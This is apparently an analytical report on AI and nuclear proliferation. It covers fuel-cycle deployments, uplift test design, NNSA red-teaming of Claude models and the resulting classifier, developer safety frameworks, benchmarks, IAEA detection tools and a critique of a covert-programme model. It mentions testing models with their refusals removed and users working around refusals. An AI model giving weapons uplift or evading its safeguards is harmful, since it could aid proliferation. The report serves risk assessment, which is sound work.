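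A new plant would benefit greatly from this kind of advice, because inexperienced staff have the most trouble with faults in the early years. It would also have the least information to give the tool, because it has no history of normal operation and its manuals may be incomplete. A general-purpose model can still suggest causes from its knowledge of similar machines. Engineers then have to test the suggestions on the equipment, which takes time and spare parts and sometimes destroys the equipment being tested.

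### Running a large project

Centrus Energy, which is expanding its uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, also uses AI, through work with the software company Palantir that began in January 2026. Centrus's *Centrus Partners with Palantir to Drive Cost Savings and Unlock Operational Efficiencies* (2026) lists project controls, engineering, manufacturing, the supply chain and regulatory compliance among the uses. The software connects systems that the company had kept separate, some of them classified. Within about six weeks, the two companies had identified nearly $300 million in potential savings. They also expect to shorten manufacturing times and start up new capacity sooner.

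The savings are the companies' own estimate, and Centrus had not yet achieved them. Even so, the case is good evidence that AI can help in the most sensitive part of the fuel cycle. But Centrus already had a proven technology, a site, a major construction contractor and a budget of several billion dollars. The AI helps Centrus coordinate these resources and would have had little to do without them.

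Agents could take over more of the coordination. The drafting tool that Sinha Roy and colleagues tested already divided its work among agents that planned, researched, wrote and reviewed. Current agents can work on a large task for hours, and a team of them could maintain schedules, check documents for contradictions and warn of a delay before it affects other work. This might help a new programme more than any single technical answer, given how many past programmes failed through poor management. But the failures that Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer describe had much to do with power and motivation. An agent could have recorded the missed deadlines, but it could not have stopped a ruler from interfering or made an absent scientist turn up.

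### Where help matters along the fuel cycle

In mining, milling and conversion, AI mainly helps lower costs. None of these steps yields weapons material, so better software would change the economics of the industry more than the risk of proliferation.

Saving time or staff would matter most in enrichment, because enrichment can produce weapons material and a new programme has the most to learn there. The nuclear specialists whom Bajema and Zarka surveyed thought AI could help optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, but that the complexity of the process and a shortage of data would limit the benefit. The shortage affects outsiders far more than companies such as Centrus. A newcomer could use AI for work that resembles ordinary engineering, such as calculations, software, documentation and project planning, but would still have to obtain the equipment and learn to run it.

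Fuel fabrication involves a lot of inspection and record-keeping, which suits AI well. According to the Department of Energy, INL is developing its own tools that could be used in fabrication plants. A plant making ordinary reactor fuel does not further enrich the uranium it receives, so the benefit of AI there is again mostly commercial.

Most published deployments concern reactors, because reactor operators have decades of data, share much of their experience through industry bodies and save money when inspections go faster. Tools that help a country build and run a reactor could in principle bring it a step closer to plutonium for a weapon, but many countries have run reactors without AI, and the country would still have to reprocess the spent fuel to separate the plutonium.

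Reprocessing, like enrichment, is highly sensitive and poorly documented in public. Allison and Herzog expect that language models may guide decisions about reprocessing, enrichment and reactor modelling. AI could help plan the work and interpret measurements. But the work takes place behind heavy shielding with intensely radioactive material, and few organisations have run such plants, so there is little relevant experience to train a model on. Obtaining a plant and trained operators would remain the main obstacles.

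AI help with waste and clean-up is valuable and carries little proliferation risk. Savannah River National Laboratory, in South Carolina, is building AI models for waste management and environmental clean-up from more than 70 years of work with nuclear materials. The laboratory hopes the models will eventually save over $150 billion, according to Interia's *Amerykanie używają AI do stworzenia narzędzia do walki z odpadami nuklearnymi*, a Polish news report.

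AI is therefore furthest advanced where operators have plenty of data and the weapons risk is low. This is partly because of secrecy and partly because enrichment and reprocessing software has few customers. The small market matters less for general-purpose models, which developers improve for other markets and anyone in the nuclear field can use.

### Small effects or fast spread

Montgomery expects emerging technologies, including AI, to have little net effect on proliferation over time, because they face the same obstacles to adoption and integration that slowed the use of Khan's stolen plans, and because other states respond to them. Governments tightened export controls after discovering Iraq's secret programme, and later in response to Khan, and Montgomery expects them to do the same if a new technology makes weapons much easier to acquire. He also thinks AI might speed up the prototyping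 of parts for a weapons programme and help analysts find the places that make them.

The industrial record supports Montgomery's point about integration. Even in well-run organisations, AI has become useful by fitting into plants, data systems and review procedures that took decades to build. A new programme would have to create these while learning to use the AI.

The argument is weaker on adoption. Montgomery's discussion of AI is mostly about tools for detecting proliferation, such as a machine-learning pilot that searched news articles and missed known risks. He warns against using off-the-shelf systems for that purpose and describes AI as fragile and hard to interpret. A model that explains a textbook or writes a program needs much less adapting than a detection system. Southern Nuclear's employees built their own applications, which is hard to reconcile with organisations taking a long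 time to find any use for AI.

Allison and Herzog base their reply on this difference. A specialised nuclear tool gets built only if someone will pay for it. AI companies train general models to be good at mathematics, programming and science because there is demand for those skills everywhere, and a weapons programme can use the same skills. So Allison and Herzog expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies. They compare the ready supply of skilled users to the drone-racing hobbyists who became the core of Ukraine's military drone operations.

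They are plainly right about how fast AI is spreading, but a state can adopt it quickly and still take years to master enrichment. The comparison with Ukraine supports less than they want it to. Drone racers had practised flying machines much like the ones they later flew in the war, whereas using a chatbot at work teaches a person nothing about running an enrichment plant.

Allison and Herzog reply that AI may also replace some tacit knowledge. A current model does have an advantage over the documents that Khan sold, because an engineer can describe a failed test to it, ask what might have caused the failure, and come back with the next result. A model can explain some of the reasons and likely causes that experienced staff know, but it cannot supply a technician's manual skill or familiarity with the quirks of a particular machine.

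How much this conversation would save a new programme is still unknown. The industrial deployments cannot settle this, because their users were experts who could recognise a bad answer. Allison and Herzog accept that models' expertise is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. In their worst case, AI rivals a whole weapons design team within a few years, but producing fissile material would still be the bottleneck.

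### An accelerator, for whom?

Bajema and Zarka take a position between these. With funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they spent a year interviewing and surveying specialists and holding a workshop. They concluded that AI's effect on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons has so far been "evolutionary" rather than revolutionary. Their respondents broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps those who already have skills and resources more than those who have neither. For nuclear weapons, they expect gains in efficiency, but point out that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium and does not greatly reduce the overall cost and risk of a weapons programme.

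They also ask why a weapons programme would use AI at all, a question others tend to skip. Traditional methods solved many of the problems long ago, and a cautious organisation may prefer a proven method to a new one that sometimes produces false information. The cost of a custom model, including data, computers and specialists, might also outweigh the benefit. These are good reasons not to expect states to build special AI systems for enrichment. They apply much less to a general-purpose model that costs almost nothing to try and that the programme's engineers may already be using for other work.

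The survey collected informed opinion and did not measure what a person can do with a model. Between 20 and 42 people answered each nuclear question, most of them from the United States and allied countries. The study is dated September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, particularly at long tasks. Bajema and Zarka named developments that would change their assessment, including AI that controls capable robots and AI that matches human knowledge in every field. Models have moved quickly towards the second, but robots that could take over a skilled technician's work in a nuclear plant are much further off.

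The study concludes that, in general, well-resourced states with existing expertise benefit most from AI. However, its discussion of nuclear weapons suggests that AI may do more for countries newly seeking them than for established nuclear powers, which have already optimised their designs. Both can be true if the largest gain goes to a state in between, with capable engineers and some industry but no mature weapons programme. Such a state can check a model's answers and act on them, and it still has a lot to learn.

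## What tests of AI models for nuclear risk have shown

Bajema and Zarka asked experts what AI adds to a weapons programme, but measuring it would require comparing people who work with a model against people who work without one. No company or government appears to have published such a trial for the nuclear fuel cycle. The closest equivalent is a series of tests that the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has run on Anthropic's models since April 2024. Its findings are not public.

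### How a nuclear uplift test would work

The best-developed test design comes from biology. In a trial summarised in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one group had two days and the internet to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, while another had a Claude model with its protections removed. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic expressed uplift as the ratio between the two groups' scores. A nuclear trial could use the same design, but every part would be harder to carry out.

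The choice of participants would largely decide what the trial could show. They should resemble the staff of a state that might gain from AI, who would be experienced engineers from other industries working in teams. Such engineers are harder to recruit than amateurs, and hiring enough of them for weeks at a time would be expensive. With only a few teams, one unusually good team could determine the result.

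The organisers cannot ask participants to enrich uranium, so they would have to use substitute tasks. They might set ordinary engineering problems that need similar skills, such as diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar machine or planning a large project with incomplete information. These problems are safe to hand out, but a good score on them is only indirect evidence that a model would help with enrichment. Tasks closer to the real work would give better evidence, but the test papers would be sensitive.

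The testers would also need a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Otherwise the test would measure the model's willingness to help as well as its knowledge, even though a determined user may find a way around refusals.

How much uplift a test finds depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), the safety document released with the model, defines uplift against what a well-resourced team could do without frontier models, for instance with only the best models available in 2023. A new model may add a lot against that baseline but almost nothing compared with a rival's model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic's risk report similarly distinguishes the "marginal" risk that the company's own systems add to those of other developers from the "absolute" risk if every developer had similar models and practices.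 A government worried about proliferation needs to know the absolute risk, since a covert programme can use whichever model it likes.

The hardest part of testing a model is marking its answers. Any nuclear engineer can mark an answer about reactor physics, but the people who know the right answers about sensitive details of enrichment work for governments or enrichment companies and are not allowed to disclose them. To anyone else, a confident wrong answer looks much like a correct one, although it could delay a programme by months. Outside researchers can therefore run only a partial test, using public material that people can also find through textbooks and search engines.

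A grader with a security clearance can judge answers that involve classified information but cannot publish the grades, because revealing which answers were correct would confirm the secrets in them. A full test therefore needs government specialists, a secure computer system and the developer's cooperation. Its details will probably stay secret even if everyone involved wants to publish them.

In the 2024 system card for its o1 model, OpenAI reported results on nuclear questions drawn from unclassified information and wrote that a comprehensive assessment would require work with the Department of Energy.

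Even a complete set of test scores would be hard to translate into a change in proliferation risk. Anthropic acknowledges this problem for biology, where it does not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and the tests use stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. The problem is even harder for enrichment, because a project takes years and most of the likely failures happen while people are building and running a plant, which no test lasting days or weeks could include.

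### What NNSA tested and what became public

In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA staff were "red-teaming" Anthropic's models, which means attacking them to find out how they fail. The staff wanted to know whether people could misuse the models for purposes such as developing weapons. The pilot began with Claude 3 Sonnet, also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed it was the first use of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, in a top secret environment.

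Anthropic has since said it sought a government partner because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it, and they used it to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations. The partnership continued after the change of president in January 2025, though Axios had wondered whether such testing partnerships would.

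The public knows who did the testing, when it started, which two models were tested first and what kind of facility the testers used. Anthropic also published accuracy figures for the classifier, but these measure how well it sorts conversations, not how much Claude knows. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has released the red-teaming tasks, the red-teaming scores, the number of testers or a conclusion about uplift. Anthropic told Axios it would share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could do their own tests.

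Anthropic's decision to build a classifier is weak evidence that NNSA found something alarming. A company might build one as a precaution, and NNSA could have drawn up its list of warning signs from what it knows about weapons, regardless of Claude's answers in testing. The absence of a public alarm is equally weak evidence that the models are harmless, because a government that found a serious weakness would have good reason to have it fixed quietly.

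Publishing the red-teaming results might not settle the matter either. Red-teamers look for the worst answer they can get from a model. This can show that the model produces sensitive information, but showing how much better a user does with it than with other sources requires a comparison group, and the public accounts don't mention one.

The results are also becoming outdated, because Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024 and Anthropic has released many stronger models since. In February 2026 the company wrote that it was still working closely with the Department of Energy to model nuclear weapons risks properly, but it did not say which AI models the department had tested by then.

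### Where nuclear risk stands in company policies

The large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for in their models and the protections they will add if they find any. Early frameworks usually grouped nuclear weapons with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as "CBRN". An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, set its weapons thresholds for all four together.

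In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). States with such programs are plausibly the ones that AI could help most with the fuel cycle.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic explains the change in a footnote to its risk report from the same month, arguing that knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more, whereas radiological and nuclear threats are "more bottlenecked by access to materials". It presents the narrower focus as a choice "for the time being".

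A separate threshold in Anthropic's current policy concerns models that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as weapons development. For now, the company evaluates only AI research under this threshold. A new nuclear programme's team would also be neither large nor top-tier, so a model could save it years of work without reaching the threshold.

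The system cards from 2026 follow the same pattern. The May card for Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describe the same five automated tests related to weapons, all in biology. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for either model, because it judged that neither went beyond what its strongest models could already do. Anthropic's published summary for the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 again discusses chemical and biological weapons and the risks of autonomous AI. The September card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers for general use, names biology and cybersecurity as examples of fields where the model has extra restrictions.

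The materials argument is convincing when applied to small groups, but weaker for a state that already has uranium, money and factories and mainly lacks the experience to run the sensitive steps.

Anthropic's broader criteria for choosing which risks to study also help explain the decision. The company gives priority to threats with high expected damage, a clear role for AI and some historical precedent, and to threats that emerge with little warning. A nuclear programme needs large, detectable plants, so governments have more time to react to one than to a small biological laboratory. Putting biology first is a reasonable way to divide limited effort, but it is a judgement about priorities, and the missing evaluation does not show that Claude gives no nuclear uplift.

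By 2025, other developers had also separated nuclear risk from other risks or were treating it only as part of a larger category. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological risk from the categories with firm thresholds to a group for further research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, set thresholds for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework of August 2025 relied on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

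Google DeepMind instead kept a single CBRN threshold in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, so nuclear weapons remain formally in scope. But because one result covers four very different kinds of weapon, a finding that a model stayed below the threshold does not show how it did on nuclear questions or how thoroughly it was tested on them.

### Government institutes and industry research

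Government bodies that test AI have published little more. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks. That October, President Biden told the Department of Energy and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. In November, the institute set up a task force with several agencies, including the Department of Energy, whose subjects included nuclear and radiological security. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That September, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered general performance, security and political censorship but did not measure nuclear uplift.

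The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers chemistry and biology in detail but has no equivalent coverage of nuclear work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise devotes its weapons chapter to biological and chemical weapons. Both reports concentrate on the areas where there is evidence. Their scant coverage of nuclear weapons does not mean that the institutes tested for uplift and found none.

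The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, spent a year on preliminary research into a related question with nuclear security experts. It concluded that AI could accelerate existing threats to nuclear infrastructure more than create new ones. It is concerned that AI might help people overcome barriers to acquiring nuclear material or sabotaging a nuclear facility. Like Bajema and Zarka's survey, this research is expert analysis, and the Forum did not measure how much a model would help someone do either.

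### What public benchmarks measure

Public benchmarks exist for some dangerous knowledge, but they barely cover the fuel cycle. The best known, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of 2024, has questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but none on nuclear weapons. In 2023, specialists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published NuclearQA, a set of 100 questions about the nuclear field in general. It tests whether a model knows open nuclear science, but a high score would not show that the model provides uplift.

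*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests the policy advice that models give to states, rather than their ability to assist with the nuclear fuel cycle. The researchers asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 invented situations. In 76 of them, the state had to decide how far to escalate a crisis. The others dealt with arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to seek nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country that the model was advising and asked every question five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses.

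The models differed most over escalation. ERNIE chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 percent of its answers, the lowest share, and GLM did so in 23 percent, the highest. Both are Chinese models. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between any two models on whether a state should seek nuclear weapons.

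These results matter to governments that use AI for advice, but they don't measure how well a model can give technical help. The questions have no correct answers, and whether a model recommends building a bomb doesn't show whether it can explain how to build one. A model that always recommends restraint might still be excellent at explaining how a machine works.

In the study, all five runs of the same question produced the same choice for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so a single run can be misleading. If a model is also inconsistent on technical questions, a tester who asks once might miss a correct answer that a persistent user would eventually get. However, a user who gets several different answers would still have to work out which one is right.

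### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, doubts that there is yet a risk to guard against. In October 2025 she told WIRED, for an article on the classifier, that Anthropic's work with NNSA rested on an unsubstantiated assumption that its models would develop nuclear capabilities without further training on sensitive material. She argued that if a model never learned such material, testers who fail to extract it can't tell much about how thorough their questions were. She also objected to giving lightly regulated private companies access to sensitive national security data.

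This fits her wider criticism, in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, that Anthropic has focused from the start on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm current AI can do, including through ordinary chatbot errors.

Anthropic rejected the criticism. It told WIRED that much of its safety work is building protections against risks before they arise, and it gave the classifier as an example. It did not claim in its reply that Claude already has the ability in question. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a company should prepare for a capability that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

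On the public evidence, Khlaaf is right that the capability is unsubstantiated. She may also be right that a model without secret training data cannot simply reproduce secrets. But a model can provide uplift without secrets, because models learn the ordinary engineering that a new enrichment programme would need.

One of the biology tests in the Opus 5 card suggests that models can also be useful where their training data do not contain the answer. The model had to find patterns in unpublished data and design new sequences, and Anthropic judged that it matched top specialists in the American labour market. But the test gave the model experimental measurements to work from, and a nuclear programme with no working plant would have few to provide.

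NNSA could narrow the disagreement without revealing any answers by naming the models it has tested and the baseline it used, and by stating in general terms whether the models gave more help than a competent engineer could find elsewhere. The agency would have to weigh the risk that, if some models proved much more useful than others, a covert programme could learn from the published result which one to choose.

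## Whether AI helps hidden programmes more than it helps detection

Inspectors and intelligence agencies can use AI too, so a covert programme that benefits from AI is not necessarily more likely to stay hidden. Nobody has measured which side gains more. AI clearly saves inspectors time at sites they already know about, but there is much less evidence that it helps them find undeclared plants. The main attempt to compare the two sides is a mathematical model by Allison and Herzog, and its result depends heavily on how quickly they assume detection will improve.

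### How inspectors and governments find undeclared work

The IAEA's basic method is material accounting. A state reports how much nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors count, measure and sample the material to check the report. Seals and cameras provide a record between visits. In 2025 the Agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

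Accounting covers only what a state has declared. To look for anything undeclared, the Agency compares the declaration with other information. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, lists scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media among the Agency's open sources. Analysts also compare satellite images of the same place from different dates, which can reveal new construction or a change in activity.

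Governments also contribute intelligence to detection efforts. Some IAEA investigations of undeclared nuclear work began with outside information, which the Agency then had to check for itself. Trade records can show who is buying equipment for a fuel-cycle plant, and similar orders from several customers helped expose the Khan network.

Satellites can partly make up for missing inspectors. The IAEA has had none in North Korea since 2009, yet it followed construction of an extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant from mid-September 2026 until the exterior was complete in late October, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026), although detecting the work did not stop it.

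Verifying what happens inside a plant requires access, which is a political matter. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but military strikes prevented an inspection due the next day. In November 2026 the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Libnanews' *Irão* (2026). A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would allow inspections at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Ruling out undeclared work takes time even in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol. The EEAS counted 63 such states whose evaluation the Agency had not finished.

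Discovery can also come late. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Iran had still not credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three sites, which the Agency linked to a programme that ran until the early 2000s.

### AI on the inspectors' side

The clearest gain so far is in reviewing surveillance video. Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, check thousands of hours of footage from nuclear sites. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has developed a tool that picks out the periods when something relevant may have happened. Its *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the number of events needing close manual review in a six-month period from 700 to 11.

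Off-the-shelf image models do not recognise many of the objects that matter at nuclear sites, and those objects differ between plants. The tool described in *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a general image model with a small classifier trained separately for each camera and area of interest. The team includes IAEA staff, and both inspectorates tested the tool. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still catches everything that matters, but gives no miss rate. The tool could free inspectors for other work, but it cannot detect a plant that has no safeguards cameras.

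AI tools for sorting documents are more relevant to undeclared work, because a state's scientists may publish research that does not fit its declaration. An early example is NukeLM, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. To build it, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) trained an existing language model further on about 1.5 million abstracts from a US Department of Energy database, then taught it to decide whether an abstract concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, so that analysts would know which papers to read first.

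NukeLM classified 95.7 percent of the abstracts correctly, compared with 95.1 percent for the same model without the nuclear training. Both figures are less impressive than they look, because only about 12 percent of the abstracts used to teach the task concerned the fuel cycle, and a program that labelled every abstract irrelevant would be right about 88 percent of the time. NukeLM found 80 percent of the relevant abstracts, and 83 percent of those it flagged were relevant. The model sorts abstracts by subject and cannot judge intent. Burke and colleagues counted nuclear physics and general reactor studies as fuel-cycle work, and point out that using nuclear technology is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing.

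By 2024 the IAEA had built a prototype that ranked new documents by relevance and assigned them to parts of the fuel cycle. Attention has since turned to general language models that search a document library and answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of a workshop with 30 outside experts, notes that this method provides references, whereas training a model further is expensive and needs regular updates.

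The workshop summary also concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. Some of its reasoning is out of date, such as the statement that AI "does not reason". A better argument for human control is that an accusation of cheating can have grave consequences for a state, so the Agency needs people who can explain the evidence and be held accountable for the decision.

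Developers have few examples on which to train or test a detection system, because few hidden programmes have come to light and images of them are often sensitive. Better models will not solve this shortage, and software cannot collect more evidence from the field. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* lists AI analytics among the Agency's needs, along with new laboratory instruments and more capacity to analyse environmental samples.

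Trade data are more plentiful. In 2019 and 2020, NTI and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, applied machine learning to more than 4 million trade records and found 50 new leads. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated preparation of the data saved hundreds of hours and identified twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work. A lead is only a reason to investigate, so the figures don't show how many of these entities were doing anything illegal. One expert interviewed for the report recommended using trade, satellite and government data together, because weak sources can be stronger when combined.

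### Pan and Cheng's proposals

Language models could do more of this work. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, suggest using them to advise exporters on the rules, flag controlled goods, investigate buyers and look for anomalies in very large numbers of transactions. Models that interpret images could help customs officers recognise sensitive items, and guards could search surveillance footage by asking questions in ordinary language. Pacific Northwest and Sandia national laboratories are already developing a related tool to look for anomalies in data from reprocessing plants and alert IAEA inspectors to possible diversion.

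Pan and Cheng think companies have too little incentive to build such tools. They compare the security risks of AI to pollution, a cost that neither the producer nor the customer pays. They propose taxing AI products according to how much each adds to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers could offset the tax by funding nonproliferation work or building detection tools.

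The tax would be hard to set for nuclear risk, since nobody has published a measurement of how much uplift a model gives in fuel-cycle work. Pan and Cheng accept that exact measurement may be impossible. Rewarding useful detection tools is more practical, because a government can test whether a tool helps its analysts without knowing how dangerous the developer's other products are.

They also wanted the 2026 NPT review conference to discuss beneficial uses of AI, but the conference ended without an agreed document. Shortly before the conference, Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, described the AI discussions at treaty meetings as vague. Alvira proposed starting with technical uses such as IAEA safeguards, where agreement might be easier than on AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

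### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog expect proliferators to benefit from steady commercial progress in AI. They expect detection to improve in jumps, because governments have tended to adopt new methods after a crisis, as they did with the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's programme. Validating new detection tools or getting states' consent to use them can also take years.

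Their Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the gap between the two sides:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection, D is the international community's ability to detect, and t is the number of years since 2025. A positive index favours the hidden programme. P follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling:

P(t) = Pmax / [1 + (Pmax/P₀ − 1)e^(−gt)]

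The index determines the probability that a covert attempt is detected:

Pr(t) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) / [1 + e^(κ·RAI(t) + θ)]

The paper also prints this formula without π₀ and with the sign reversed, which would make detection more likely as P grows. The version above fits the paper's argument and results.

The expected number of undetected attempts over T years is the rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over time:

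R(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λ(t)[1 − Pr(t)] dt

The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R(T)). In the simpler scenarios the rate of attempts, λ, stays constant. In the others it rises as hiding becomes easier:

λ(t) = λ₀[1 + η / (1 + e^(−β(RAI(t) − τ)))]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| P₀, D₀ | Starting values of P and D | 20 and 50 |
| Pmax | Ceiling on P, standing for limits set by materials and physics | 120 |
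| g | Growth rate of P per year | 0.23, 0.33 or 1.19 |
| Δ | Size of each jump in D | 5 in year 3 and 4 in year 7 |
| κ | How sharply the chance of detection responds to the index | 0.4 |
| θ | Shift in the index value at which detection falls | 0 |
| π₀ | Lowest possible chance of detection | 0.10 |
| λ₀ | Basic rate of covert attempts per year | 0.05 |
| η | Maximum proportional increase in attempts | 3 |
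| β | How quickly attempts increase with the index | 0.10 |
| τ | Index value at which half of that increase has occurred | 40 |

The basic rate of 0.05 comes from assuming that about ten technologically advanced states could start a secret programme, each with a 0.5 percent chance of doing so in any year.

### Two scenarios

In the "Limited AI" scenario, g is 0.23, which Allison and Herzog equate with a doubling every three years. In "Transformative AI", g is 1.19, for a doubling every seven months. The formulas give these values:

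| Year | D | P, Limited AI | RAI, Limited AI | P, Transformative AI | RAI, Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | −30 | 20 | −30 |
| 3 | 55 | 34 | −21 | 105 | +50 |
| 5 | 55 | 46 | −9 | 118 | +63 |
| 7 | 59 | 60 | +1 | 120 | +61 |
| 10 | 59 | 80 | +21 | 120 | +61 |

With Limited AI, P exceeds D after about 6.3 years. The chance of detection soon falls close to its minimum of 10 percent, so each attempt has about a 90 percent chance of going undetected. Multiplying the remaining 3.7 years by 0.05 attempts a year and by 0.9 gives about 0.17 undetected attempts. With Transformative AI, P exceeds D after only 1.1 years, and the same calculation over the remaining 8.9 years gives 0.40.

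Allison and Herzog also model a detection "moonshot", a large early investment that raises D by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and increases κ to 0.6. Their results for ten years are below, with the chance of at least one undetected attempt in brackets.

| Scenario | Ordinary detection | Detection "moonshot" |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 (16%) | 0.003 (0.3%) |
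| Transformative AI | 0.40 (33%) | 0.39 (32%) |
| Transformative AI, with attempts rising | 1.44 (76%) | 0.90 (59%) |

The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk when AI progress is slow, but delays the moment P overtakes D by only about four months when progress is fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection would not be enough in the fast case, and that governments would also have to control the enabling technologies or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

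### What the result depends on

Allison and Herzog present the index as a heuristic, not a forecast, and offer an online version in which readers can change the assumptions. The result depends largely on the starting values and curve shapes, which Allison and Herzog judged plausible but did not estimate from data.

The most important assumption is that AI does not help detection. D takes the same path whether AI progress is slow or extremely fast, even though inspectors' tools are built on the same technology. If D instead followed the same kind of curve as P, with the same growth rate and ceiling but starting from 50, the Transformative AI result would fall from 0.40 to about 0.13, and the Limited AI result to almost zero. The evidence for this alternative is no better than for the original assumption, but it changes the answer to the question the model is meant to explore.

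The ceiling on P matters almost as much. P can rise to 120, while D stops at 59, or at 82 with the moonshot, so the hidden programme eventually gets ahead in every scenario. Even with Limited AI and the moonshot, P overtakes D after 10.3 years, just outside the ten-year period. The moonshot therefore postpones most of the risk that it seems to remove. If the ceiling on P were below 50, no rate of AI progress would put hidden programmes ahead. Allison and Herzog tested only ceilings from 100 to 140, all well above the highest value of D.

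The detection formula also makes the chance of discovery change abruptly. With ordinary detection, it is 98 percent when D leads by 10 points and 12 percent when D trails by 10. At the start it is practically 100 percent, although Allison and Herzog say they chose κ to match an IAEA goal of about 90 percent. That goal is for detecting the diversion of significant amounts of nuclear material, so it is a poor guide to the chance of finding an unknown plant.

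In the scenario where AI advances fastest, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would reduce the risk by about 6 percent by Allison and Herzog's own formula, because the chance of escape would fall only from 90 to 85 percent. In their policy advice, they write incorrectly that it would halve the risk.

Allison and Herzog's case for investing early in detection is more robust. Earlier investment gives more time to respond if hidden programmes are gaining, and better monitoring is still useful if they are not. Allison and Herzog propose that governments, monitoring bodies and technology companies jointly fund new sensors and inspection tools and bring them into use faster. The claim that detection will fail against fast-moving AI is much weaker, because it depends on the high ceiling and on detectors gaining nothing from AI.

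### Observations that could set the parameters

Some data on detection exist. The IAEA acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to Parada and colleagues, and Xinhua reports more than 2,800 for 2025. The number grew fivefold in eight years, doubling about every three and a half years, which is close to the pace Allison and Herzog assume for P with Limited AI. It fell in 2020, however, and changed little from 2021 to 2023. The chance of detection does not rise in proportion to the number of images, so these counts cannot simply replace D.

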